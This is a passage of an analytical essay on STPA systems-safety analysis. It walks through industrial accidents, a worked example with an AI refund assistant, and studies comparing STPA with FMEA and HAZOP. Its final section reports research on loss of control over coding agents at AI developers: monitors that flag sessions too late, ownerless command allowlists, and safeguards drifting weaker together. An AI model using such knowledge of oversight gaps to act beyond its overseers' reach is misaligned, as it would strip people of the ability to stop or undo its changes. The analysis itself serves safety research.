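According to Leveson's earlier study, however, the control software was supposed to reset the system after an alarm of this kind. It did so after the first alarm that night but not after the second, so the gas line stayed shut. The Safety Board could not explain why, and Leveson recommended a close look at the software. The design of the Moerdijk plant had a conflict between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it, whatever happened to the reset, but if the software had a bug, then a component also failed. The older methods might have caught the hazard too, since low nitrogen flow is the kind of deviation that a HAZOP team looks for.

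### The control loop and the process model

STAMP describes such events with a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or software, sends control actions to something it controls and gets feedback about the result. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls, and bases its next action on that model. In a person, the process model is a mental picture, and in a simple program it may be a few stored variables. ("Model" here does not mean a trained network.)

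The process model can be wrong even when every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial by the handbook's co-author, illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. As the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, sensors in its feet picked up the vibration and signalled a touchdown. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required. The lander was still about 40 metres up, and it fell. Nobody had told the software engineers to expect false signals from the legs.

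Thomas also lists four conditions for controlling anything, which he takes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller needs a suitable goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and an adequate model of how it behaves. At Moerdijk the operators had a goal and could affect the process, although their unit had no emergency stop button. They struggled more to find out its state, because the reactors contained too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots and the screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

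Their process model was also wrong. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, so they considered a runaway reaction impossible. That belief came from a test Shell ran in 1977, at 130°C, on the catalyst then in use. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the test. The operators also expected readings to fluctuate during warming, so the fluctuations on their screens did not worry them.

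The Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) judged the operators more harshly than Leveson does. It concluded that they had several reasons to stop the process and were able to stop it, but wrongly let it continue past alarms and critical limits. Leveson asks why continuing made sense to them. The panel operator and the team leader both had experience of normal production, but neither had started this unit after a catalyst change, which happens only every three or four years. The control system was set up for normal production and gave them little help. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concluded that control systems should keep a process stable during start-up too. The Safety Board came closer to Leveson's view when it wrote that Shell had put the operators in a position where they could not foresee the consequences of their decisions.

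### Three levels of causes

Leveson's disagreement with ordinary accident reports is mostly about where to stop asking. Her 2026 paper separates causes into three levels:

| Level | What it covers | At Moerdijk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What | The events that directly led to the loss | Gas built up and the reactor exploded |
| 2. Who and how | The conditions that produced those events | Too few sensors, a shut-off that trapped gas, operators who added heat |
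| 3. Why | The weak controls that allowed those conditions | No new test when the catalyst changed, poor training for start-up, inspectors who mainly checked that procedures existed on paper |

Level 1 events are usually specific to one accident. Adding temperature sensors would make this reactor safer, but a firm that fails to test what it changes will have other accidents elsewhere. Shell's plant in Nanhai, China, had the same design. A runaway there had already got hundreds of degrees hotter than engineers had thought possible, but nobody at Shell revised the estimate. Leveson therefore expects the largest gains from work on level 3.

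The evidence for level 3 is also the weakest. Leveson worked from the official report, Shell's public website and her general knowledge of the industry, and she wrote that her diagram of the organisation almost certainly did not match the real one. She argues that the exact boxes matter little, because somebody should have held each responsibility. That is a fair basis for improving the plant, but it is less convincing as an explanation of this explosion, since an investigator who looks for weak oversight after an accident will nearly always find some. Many of her entries on management are questions she would have liked the investigators to ask.

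### Safety as an emergent property

STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how parts interact and cannot be determined by examining any single part. For example, a shut-off valve is neither safe nor unsafe on its own, because closing it both protects the flare and traps the gas.

Designers can't build safety into the parts one by one, so the system needs controls on how the parts interact. Leveson and Thomas compare this to air traffic. If every airline picked the best time and route for its own passengers, too many aircraft would arrive at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic controllers therefore enforce a constraint, the minimum distance between aircraft, even though some flights have to take a worse route. In STAMP, "control" also includes pressure valves, maintenance rules, insurance contracts and a firm's culture. An accident happens when the controls fail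 to enforce a constraint.

This leads Leveson to define risk in STAMP by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints. Engineers normally define it by the probability of a failure and the severity of its effects. She and Thomas distrust the usual probabilities because software and people do not fail at random the way worn bearings do. They mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

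The definition lets the retailer compare some controls without knowing how many customers ask for a refund twice. A line in the refund assistant's prompt that asks customers about earlier requests is a weak control because it depends on honest answers, while a block in the payment software is a strong one. But if the block costs €20,000 to build, the retailer needs to know whether customers get double refunds 50 times a year or 5,000 times to decide whether it is worth the money. Leveson's definition doesn't provide that number, though the retailer could count double refunds in the payment ledger. The case for doing without probabilities is much stronger for a new system, or for a loss so large that nobody can wait for the data.

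### Step one: losses and hazards

STPA has four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how those actions could happen. The refund assistant is small enough to take through all four. The aim is to explain the €80 double refund, which happened even though every part met its specification.

The retailer's managers and customers might agree on two losses:

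- **L-1:** The retailer loses money by paying refunds that it does not owe.
- **L-2:** A customer does not get a refund that the retailer owes.

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list short, at most about seven to ten, and leaving individual components out of it. "The refund tool can pay twice" would not pass, because it directs attention to the tool before anyone has looked elsewhere. "The database is out of date" names a possible cause. Better wordings are:

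- **H-1:** The refunds issued on an order add up to more than the retailer owes on it. [L-1]
- **H-2:** A refund that the retailer owes is still unpaid after the deadline in its policy. [L-2]

The labels in brackets link each hazard to a loss. H-1 does not always lead to L-1, because an honest customer may send the money back.

The analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 gives the constraint that the refunds on an order must never exceed the amount owed. The analysts can also add a constraint for when prevention fails, requiring the retailer to notice any overpayment and try to recover the money.

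### Step two: the control structure

The analysts now draw who or what controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. A table can hold the same information, with the highest authority first:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Approving staff | Set an hourly target | Approvals per hour, costs |
| Approving staff | Refunds above €200 | Approve or refuse | The request and the order record |
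| Model | Refund tool | Request a refund | The order record, updated overnight |
| Refund tool | Payments | Pay, or pass to staff | Amount requested, log of payments |

The customer is missing from the first column, even though a complaint starts the process, because STPA doesn't count triggering a response as control. Leveson and Thomas point out that a pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to react but has no authority over it. A complaint is an input for the same reason. The AI laboratory that trains the model is also missing, because the retailer drew the boundary around the things it can change. If the laboratory and the retailer carried out the analysis together, the laboratory would appear above the model.

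Drawing the control structure can expose problems before the analysis begins. Here, it shows that managers see speed and cost but get no feedback on wrong payments. It also shows that the refund tool logs each payment immediately but checks only whether the requested amount exceeds €200. The information needed to prevent the second refund is therefore in the system within seconds, but no controller that decides on refunds checks it.

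A control structure describes which commands and reports are possible, without implying that anyone obeys the commands or that the reports are accurate. The next two steps cover disobeyed commands and inaccurate reports.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

For each control action, the analysts ask when it would lead to a hazard. They consider four cases: the controller fails to give the action, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies these cases to three of the controllers.

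| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests a refund | **UCA-1:** Model requests no refund when the retailer owes one [H-2] | **UCA-2:** Model requests a refund when the retailer has already refunded the order in full [H-1]<br>**UCA-3:** Model requests more than the retailer owes [H-1] | **UCA-4:** Model requests an owed refund after the policy's deadline [H-2] | Not applicable |
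| Staff approve a refund above €200 | **UCA-5:** Staff do not approve a refund that the retailer owes [H-2] | **UCA-6:** Staff approve a refund that the retailer has already paid [H-1] | **UCA-7:** Staff approve an owed refund after the deadline [H-2] | Not applicable |
| Managers set an hourly target | **UCA-8:** Managers set no target while a backlog delays owed refunds [H-2] | **UCA-9:** Managers set a target that leaves staff too little time to check for earlier refunds [H-1] | **UCA-10:** Managers raise the target before extra staff have started [H-1] | **UCA-11:** Managers keep a high target in force after temporary staff have left [H-1] |

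Only the managers have an entry in the last column, because a target stays in force for weeks, while a refund request is a single command and has no duration. STPA also includes people who never touch the software, such as these managers. Their target of forty requests an hour gives staff 90 seconds for each one.

UCA-2, the double refund, applies "when the retailer has already refunded the order", which is a fact about the world. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing "when the model wrongly believes that there has been no refund", because a false belief is only one possible cause, and the search for causes comes later.

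They describe the four types as provably complete. This is logically plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the columns of the table, not the contexts within them. Analysts who never think of a customer asking twice will leave out UCA-2 even if they fill in every column.

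STPA also keeps an unsafe control action on the list when a safeguard already exists. An analyst may not delete UCA-3 just because staff check large refunds. STPA considers the worst case, in which the staff are rushed or the excess is on a refund below €200.

### Step four: loss scenarios and requirements

In the last step the analysts explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas want a connected story for each, because a bare list of causes such as "database delay" and "model error" would turn the exercise back into an FMEA. For UCA-2, the main story goes like this:

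> **Scenario 1.** At 9:30 the refund tool pays €80 on an order and logs the payment. The entry will not reach the order database until midnight. At 15:00 the customer asks again. The model looks up the order, finds no refund and concludes that the retailer still owes €80. It requests the refund, as the policy requires, and the tool pays because the amount is below €200.

Here, late feedback causes a wrong process model, which leads to the unsafe action. Other scenarios can lead to the same action. A shop assistant may already have refunded the customer in cash without recording it, or the AI model may misread a correct database. The misreading is an ordinary component failure, and STPA lists it alongside the other scenarios.

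The analysts must also consider commands that go wrong on their way to the process. For example, the tool might pay a refund that the model requested, but the confirmation might get lost. If the scaffold then sends the request again, the customer gets two refunds although the model requested only one. The scenarios apply whether or not anyone means harm. Scenario 1 also covers a customer who has worked out that the database updates at night and asks twice on purpose.

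UCA-2 gives the constraint that the model must not request a refund on an order that the retailer has already refunded in full. Adding this constraint to the prompt would achieve little, because the model already obeys it as far as it can tell. For the same reason, extra training on refund cases would not help. Lowering the threshold for human approval from €200 to €50 would also fail, because staff would check the same order record, which doesn't show the earlier refund.

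The requirement has to reach the missing information. Let *D* be the total that the retailer owes on an order, *P* the sum of all refunds on it that it has paid or is in the middle of paying, and *r* the new request. The requirement is:

> The refund tool must pay a request only if *P* + *r* ≤ *D*, and must take *P* from the live payment log.

At 9:30 the sum is 0 + 80, which does not exceed 80, so the tool pays. At 15:00 it is 80 + 80 = 160, so the tool rejects the request. The tool also has to check the sum and reserve the money in a single operation. Otherwise it could check two requests that arrive in the same second against *P* = 0.

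Updating the database more often is a weaker fix. A refund paid at 9:30 stays invisible for fourteen and a half hours if the database updates nightly, and for at most five minutes if it updates every five minutes. The shorter delay stops the forgetful customer from getting a second refund, but not one who sends two requests from two browser windows.

The new check can itself cause H-2. If the bank rejects a payment but the log still lists it as in progress, the tool will refuse a customer who has received nothing. So the analysts also need to require that the tool release the reserved money once the bank reports a failure. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to return to earlier steps in this way. Each requirement is linked to a scenario, an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss, so an engineer who later wants to remove the check can look up what it is for.

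Any experienced payments engineer would probably have spotted this flaw without STPA, and the hazard was easy to find because the analysis started from a known double refund. Measuring how much the method adds requires trials on systems whose flaws the analysts do not know. The analysts' skill also matters, and Thomas says proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction.

Leveson also wants analysts to write down the assumptions a design depends on and watch for changes that break them. Perhaps the nightly update dates from when staff paid all refunds in one batch each evening, after checking the list for duplicates. The update would have been harmless then and become dangerous when the retailer introduced instant payments, much as the 1977 test no longer applied once the catalyst had changed. Analysts would record the assumption that nobody requests a second refund on an order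 between two updates. The retailer can check this every week by counting the orders that had a second request between updates.

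## Does STPA find hazards that component-based methods miss?

Researchers can test STPA on flaws that analysts do not already know about by having the analysts apply STPA and an older method to the same system, then comparing the two lists of hazards with each other or, better, with what later went wrong. Only a few such tests exist, and nearly all are small. STPA did better in most of them, and some showed little difference.

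### Predicting a fire

The comparison with HAZOP that Leveson considers the most scientific was done at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, facilitators with decades of experience led a HAZOP of its carbon dioxide removal system, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, interlocks, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". After the plant started up, it had a costly hydrogen fire.

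One contributing cause was a missing function. The valve supplying seal gas should have closed when the methanator (a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane) shut itself down, but none of the 436 actions covered this. A HAZOP team has little to notice in such a case, because a valve that stays open when nobody has specified that it should close has neither failed nor deviated from the design.

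A second team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members had long experience with the method but knew less about the plant, had not heard about the fire, and used only design information from before start-up. According to Leveson, they found the cause of the fire and the corrections it later made necessary. Both teams found the ordinary failures, such as a blocked valve. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, so it used under a quarter of the staff hours if "time" means hours of meetings.

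This is an impressive result, but the account comes from Leveson, who invented STPA. Jamal and colleagues published the original study in 2022, and Leveson's reference list appears to include John Thomas, her co-author on the STPA handbook, among them. The choice of plant also favoured STPA, because the researchers picked one where a HAZOP had already missed something important. A fairer sample would include plants where the HAZOP caught the dangerous flaw, to see whether an STPA team would catch it too.

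Leveson also doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made. Finding the cause of the fire is much more impressive if the team made 50 recommendations than if it made 2,000. The team could also ask people questions about the system. The answers could draw only on material from before start-up, but someone who knew about the fire might still have hinted at its cause by answering some questions more carefully than others.

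A comparison from the nuclear industry avoids one of these problems because analysts applied several methods afresh. Teikari's *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (2014), a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, describes how the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States applied fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and other methods to a real reactor design. Only STPA found the scenario of an accident that had happened on that design, which the analysts did not know about. But this is again a single accident, and Teikari's source is a primer on STPA by Leveson and colleagues.

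### Counting requirements and hazards

Other researchers compare everything that each method finds. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment at the University of Stuttgart in which 21 students, in three groups of seven, looked for software safety requirements. After two hours of training, each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The systems were a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students did not know what the researchers expected.

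| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA was the most productive method and the slowest. The extra time explains only part of its lead, since the STPA groups took 23% longer than the FMEA groups but listed 36% more requirements. They may even have run short of time, because each session was limited to two hours. The differences in the first column are statistically significant, but they come from nine group reports, three for each method.

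The first column is also limited, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent list of what there was to find. They instead divided each method's requirements by the total from all three methods. The shares add up to exactly 100%, but they would add up to more if the methods had overlapped and each requirement had been counted once in the total. So either no two methods ever found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, the 44% shows that STPA users wrote the longest lists, but not how much of their lists the other groups missed.

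*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) matched the hazards found by FMEA against those found by STPA. The system studied warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes the car if the driver does not react. One author had analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper, and a second author, who had not seen those results, analysed it with FMEA. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results.

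Their text counts 13 shared hazards, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. Their own matching table gives a slightly different picture. Two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the 13 shared FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA entries, which leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found. The percentages they report for each type of hazard fit this corrected count. Converted back into numbers, with some hazards belonging to several types, they are:

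| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the most relevant to maps built from components. STPA found all five interaction hazards, and FMEA found three of them. Leveson would predict this direction, but a difference of two hazards between two people is very weak evidence. Sulaman and colleagues also used the label more loosely than its strict sense, which requires every component to meet its specification. The last row provides little evidence about either method, because the system they chose had hardly any human input.

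STPA did better than FMEA on causes. For most hazards it gave several, including signals that arrive late, while the FMEA table often lists only "software defect", which gives an engineer less to work with. Leveson and colleagues at MIT and the Japanese space agency JAXA also used STPA to reanalyse an unmanned cargo spacecraft. Teikari reports that their analysis covered every cause in the existing fault trees and added others, such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. A delay of this kind is also a cause of the double refund.

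### Does STPA make the older methods unnecessary?

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says that people often consider STPA to cover a "superset" of the causes that the classical techniques identify. The spacecraft study supports this view, but in the braking study FMEA found eight hazards that are missing from the STPA list.

Some of these eight were serious. In FMEA, analysts score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, here from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores. Three failures in the braking system shared the highest result, 80 out of a possible 125. STPA found one of them, a wrong estimate of the probability of a collision, but missed the other two, which were failures in switching from automatic to manual braking and back. The scores are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a list of 22 hazards can be worse than a list of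 21 if it leaves out serious ones.

Only one person applied each method, so nobody can tell whether the method or the analyst was responsible for a missed hazard. The STPA analyst may well have been responsible for missing the switch, since a control structure should include the handover of control from the software to the driver. Similarly, the FMEA analyst might have found the two missing interaction hazards on another day. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods complemented each other in this case, since neither found every hazard.

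The extra hazards that STPA finds may also matter little. Teikari describes a 2012 thesis in which Song applied STPA to a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant that engineers had already analysed with FMEA. Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes than the earlier analysis, but none of the additional findings was particularly significant. A mature shutdown system may have few serious flaws left to find. STPA could be more useful for a new product, where engineers can still change the design cheaply.

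### Experienced analysts and beginners

Leveson accepts that researchers have made "very few scientific comparisons" of STPA with HAZOP. She argues that the published ones are often unfair to STPA because the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are new to their method and apply it badly. She adds that the systems are often very simple, which leaves few complicated interactions to find.

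The braking study partly fits this description, although it used FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues deliberately chose a simple system, and their STPA analyst had at most five years of experience in the field, while the FMEA analyst had more than twenty years in industry. The Stuttgart experiment fits less well, because STPA still performed better even though the students were beginners at nearly everything.

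Her objection applies most clearly to the 2021 Australian workshops that Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues describe in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. In three one-day sessions, eight or nine people from the mining industry examined self-driving haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely operated coal plant. They tried four methods: a guided discussion of hazards (HAZID), a version of FMEA, STPA, and SAfER, which looks at how operators make decisions. The researchers found that all four methods "identified similar information".

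Participants rated SAfER the most effective, at 3.96 out of 5, followed by STPA at 3.83, HAZID at 3.78 and FMEA at 3.70. They found STPA the hardest to learn. These ratings are opinions, not hazard counts, and there are no post-workshop ratings from the haul-truck group. Each method got about 75 minutes, whereas Thomas recommends about 40 hours of training for STPA alone. STPA also came last, after the group had discussed the same machines three times, so it isn't surprising that it produced little new. The workshops are useful to a firm planning to have beginners try STPA for an afternoon, but they are a poor test of what the method can find.

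Leveson's reply also weakens her own case for STPA. If STPA works well only in expert hands, some of its success at the fertiliser plant may be due to the experts, and a company that uses the method without such people should expect less. Teikari rates the expertise that STPA requires as high, compared with medium for FMEA and HAZOP. A HAZOP team can manage with one leader who knows the method well, but everyone on an STPA team needs to understand it.

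The hazards that STPA finds depend heavily on the control structure, which the analysts draw themselves. Suppose one analyst of the refund assistant includes the managers who set hourly targets and another stops at the staff who approve refunds. Both may fill in every column of the table correctly, but only the first will find that a high target leaves staff too little time to check for earlier refunds. STPA has no step that would show the second analyst that a controller is missing. To measure how much results vary between analysts, researchers would have to give the same system to several STPA teams and compare their diagrams and hazards. The comparisons described here used one team or one analyst per method on each system, so they cannot show how much two STPA analyses would differ.

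The evidence on time and cost is just as mixed. STPA was slower than the alternatives in Stuttgart, took about as long as FMEA on the braking system by the researchers' rough estimate, and was much faster than HAZOP at the fertiliser plant. Leveson writes that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, especially once analysts have experience, but that its cost still needs to be compared with HAZOP's. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot on the reliability of Google's services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That looks like a good return, though it's unclear from this figure what they would have found with FMEA.

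### From longer lists to fewer accidents

None of these comparisons measured whether accidents became rarer. The fertiliser study comes closest, because it checked the lists against a real fire, but the STPA team did its work after the fire, so its recommendations could not have prevented it. A correct warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and a manager with 436 actions to work through may postpone the one that would prevent an accident.

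Trials that count accidents would be hard to run in the industries where STPA is most common. Suppose a serious accident happens once in every 100 plant-years and STPA would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4,700 plant-years with STPA and as many without it, or about 470 plants in each group for a decade. Few industries have that many similar plants, and fewer would let researchers decide which safety method each plant uses.

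Online services are a more promising place to look because small failures are common there. If a retailer pays 50 double refunds a year and a new analysis leads to changes that halve the number, the drop should be visible in the payment ledger within about a year. A firm with many such products could randomly assign STPA to some and FMEA to the rest, then count incidents in both groups. This would test whether analyzing interactions prevents harm that analyzing components does not, which is the claim that matters most for software. It would not settle which method is better at preventing explosions.

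## What have systems-safety methods found in AI?

Even without trials that count accidents, researchers can compare the hazards an analysis identifies with those that tests of the model alone would reveal. They have applied STPA and related methods to a hospital warning system, an insulin pump, an image generator and the coding agents that AI developers use in-house.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues for such work by adapting seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, including that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe. One of its examples is software that predicts crime. Developers may remove bias from the model's outputs, but if police use the predictions in districts that they already over-police, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests then become training data for the next version. Dobbe argues that changes to the model alone cannot prevent this.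 He also warns that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer easily, and that whoever draws a control structure helps determine who has power over whom.

### Three AI systems, from data to use

Dobbe then worked with Rismani and colleagues on three case studies. In the first, a hospital in the Netherlands is developing a simple statistical model to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening illness in preterm babies, before they suspect it. In the second, researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without anyone approving each dose. The third covers filmmakers who use text-to-image models to draw storyboards.

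The amount of information about each case varied a lot. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper, though the lead author also met two people who work on the model. The insulin analysis drew on regular meetings with two reinforcement-learning researchers over more than half a year. For storyboarding, the team held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The team split each case into three parts, such as collecting the data, building the model and using it on the ward, and drew a control structure for each part.

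The table follows one chain of reasoning from each case:

| | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Storyboarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A baby dies or suffers harm | The patient dies or suffers harm | The company loses its reputation |
| Hazard | The doctor diagnoses sepsis too late | The artificial pancreas gives more insulin than the patient needs | The training data contain harmful content |
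| Control action | Doctor orders a blood test | Agent sets the dose | Responsible-AI team sets rules for filtering the data |
| Unsafe control action | Doctor orders no test although the baby has sepsis | Agent sets too large a dose | Team sets the rules too late |
| Loss scenario | After many false alarms, the doctor ignores a true one | The glucose monitor takes readings at a different rate than the agent expects | The team has too many reviews at once, so the product team uses old filters |
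| Requirement | The hospital must limit false alarms and track how doctors respond to alarms | The agent must not set a dose unless readings arrive at the expected rate | Nobody may train on a dataset until an analyst has approved its quality |

Rismani and colleagues' guideline doesn't cover writing requirements. They do suggest the approval step for storyboarding, but the other two requirements are examples of what would follow from their scenarios.

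The sepsis chain shows how a model can pass its tests and still contribute to a death. Suppose a model checks each baby once a day, and sepsis is developing at 5 of every 1,000 checks. The model catches 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other checks. That makes four or five true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. An audit would put the model's accuracy at 95%, but doctors on the ward would learn that most alarms are false. Rismani and colleagues argue more generally that an audit of the model could report acceptable performance while the harm comes from how a doctor reads the alarm, but they did not compare their results with an actual audit.

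The analysis of the sepsis data also found that the training data might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could then learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness, and it would look accurate in tests while giving no useful early warning. This is a more ordinary problem, and a careful data scientist could find it without drawing a control structure.

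In the insulin case, the glucose monitor and the agent may both work as specified and still cause an overdose. For example, the agent might estimate how fast glucose is rising from consecutive readings, assuming they are five minutes apart. If the monitor sends them every fifteen minutes, the agent would respond to a rise of 30 mg/dL as if it were 6 mg/dL per minute, when it is really 2. But only two of the seven loss scenarios that the analysts list for the device in operation involve this kind of mismatch. The others involve broken or badly designed parts, such as a damaged pump or a poor reward function, and FMEA would probably find most of those too.

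Storyboarding identified 47 unsafe control actions, many of which involve two teams in the same company. An approval step would stop a dataset with outdated filters from reaching the model. But it would add work for the people whose workload caused the problem, so it would help only if the company also hired more reviewers or accepted later launches.

None of these findings is based on recorded harm. The sepsis model was running in the background without doctors using its output, and the insulin agent was still at the research stage.

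### How PHASE changes STPA

Rismani and colleagues used these cases to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps the four steps of STPA but changes how analysts carry out some of them.

Analysts using PHASE consider a wider range of losses from the start. Besides death and damage, they look for poor performance, such as wasted time, and social harms, such as lost privacy or, for the artists, lost creativity. They also draw boundaries around the work of building and using a model, because developers can influence what the model learns only indirectly, through their choice of data and design.

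The largest change to the control structure is that an AI component has no fixed place in it. The sepsis warning is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it. But if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system belongs above them in the diagram, because it constrains what they do. The model is the same in both cases, so a map that lists it under "model" would not show the difference.

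Identifying unsafe control actions needed little adaptation, but PHASE adds a class of loss scenario in which the AI's capabilities change. After retraining, an update or a new use, a model's abilities may exceed what its safeguards can handle. Rismani and colleagues call this class unique to AI, which seems too strong, because Shell's outdated catalyst test at Moerdijk was the same kind of problem. This problem is probably worse for AI, because a developer can replace a model overnight without being able to list everything the new one does differently.

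Like any STPA, a PHASE analysis depends on who draws the diagram. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds examine the same system and compare their lists. Comparing them would also help show how much two STPA analyses differ.

### AI developers as the system

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to the companies that build the most capable AI. These companies use coding agents internally, and the agents may change the software that trains or monitors later models. The paper defines loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm.

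The analysis covers an invented company, based on laws and public documents, the latter mainly by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company already has substantial safeguards. People review the agent's code before it goes into shared software, automated monitors check the agent's activity, and employees can report concerns. The aim was to find out whether serious risks remain despite these safeguards.

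### Duties without an owner

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a method for checking a system that is still only a plan. Analysts start from a document that describes who will control what, then look for control loops with a missing part, safety duties assigned to nobody, and controllers whose decisions could conflict.

AI developers don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. Where these sources left out who makes a decision or how that person learns its results, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each one as met, violated or unknown.

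They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a structure of 21 control actions. The public record is fairly detailed on enforcement, such as restricting access and reviewing code. It contains much less on who sets the rules and who can change course, as these six control actions show:

| Control action | Named owner | Feedback to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what the agent may access | None | None |
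| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model if confidence in it drops | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None |
| Decide on scaling, including the scope of deployment | Executive safety officer | None |

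California law already requires the risk summaries and the incident reports. Someone at a company may be responsible for this work without appearing in public documents, so Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that nobody does it. Their document merges the rules of several companies, so it also can't show which company has which gap.

The sources also describe a safeguard that blocks commands outside an approved list, but they don't identify who maintains the list. If staff add one exception a week, each may be sensible, but there will be 52 after a year. Code reviewers would not notice the buildup because they look at one change at a time, much as the refund tool checked one payment at a time.

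Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance in authority. They found that the safety officer can widen a model's use by allowing it before the audit is complete, but found no named counterpart who can narrow it. Their own list of control actions includes the same officer's power to restrict the scope of deployment when deciding on scaling, so the gap seems smaller than they report. It is still unclear who can pause a model that is already in use, which matters because employees who notice a problem at night shouldn't first have to work out whom to call.

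### Correct commands that come too late

For the STPA part, Carlucci and colleagues used a much simpler control structure. In it, a safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output, a software engineer gives the agent tasks and permissions, and the agent changes the company's code. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, the researchers checked them, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types.

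In the example they discuss most, the command to stop an agent comes after the agent has produced something harmful. The warning may have spent too long in a queue, or the team may have needed several approvals before it could act. In the public descriptions that give a time, a person looks at a flagged session around 30 minutes after it ends. By then, other software may have started using code the agent wrote, so stopping the agent would not undo the damage.

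This can be an interaction hazard in the strict sense. The monitor flags the session, the team makes the right decision and the stop command works, each within its specified time. Making the monitor more accurate would not help. Carlucci and colleagues instead derive a constraint on the whole arrangement: when the agent works faster than its overseers can respond, the company must slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. Either measure would sacrifice some of the speed that is much of the reason for using an agent.

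### Safeguards that drift together

Erik Hollnagel's FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) starts from ordinary work in which nothing goes wrong. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as writing code or reviewing it. For each function they record what starts it, what it produces, what must be in place beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. They then connect the functions wherever the output of one affects another, and consider what happens if several are at the weaker end of their normal range at once. Hollnagel calls the combined effect resonance.

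Carlucci and colleagues divided the coding work into six functions. A developer assigns tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team checks the agent's sessions. The other two functions provide computing infrastructure and set the company's policies. Policy affects all four everyday functions, so a policy change can weaken them all at once.

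The main pattern, correlated control drift, can occur without anyone making a bad decision. Staff who want to get work done grant a few more exceptions. The monitoring team removes rules that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows, so reviewers spend less time on each change. These changes all respond to the same pressures, and they all reduce safety.

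Drift that weakens several safeguards at once matters more than the decline of a single one. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, and their misses are unrelated, one dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. If drift doubles each miss rate to 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. The increase is larger if the checks also begin to miss the same changes.

Three further patterns came out of the analysis:

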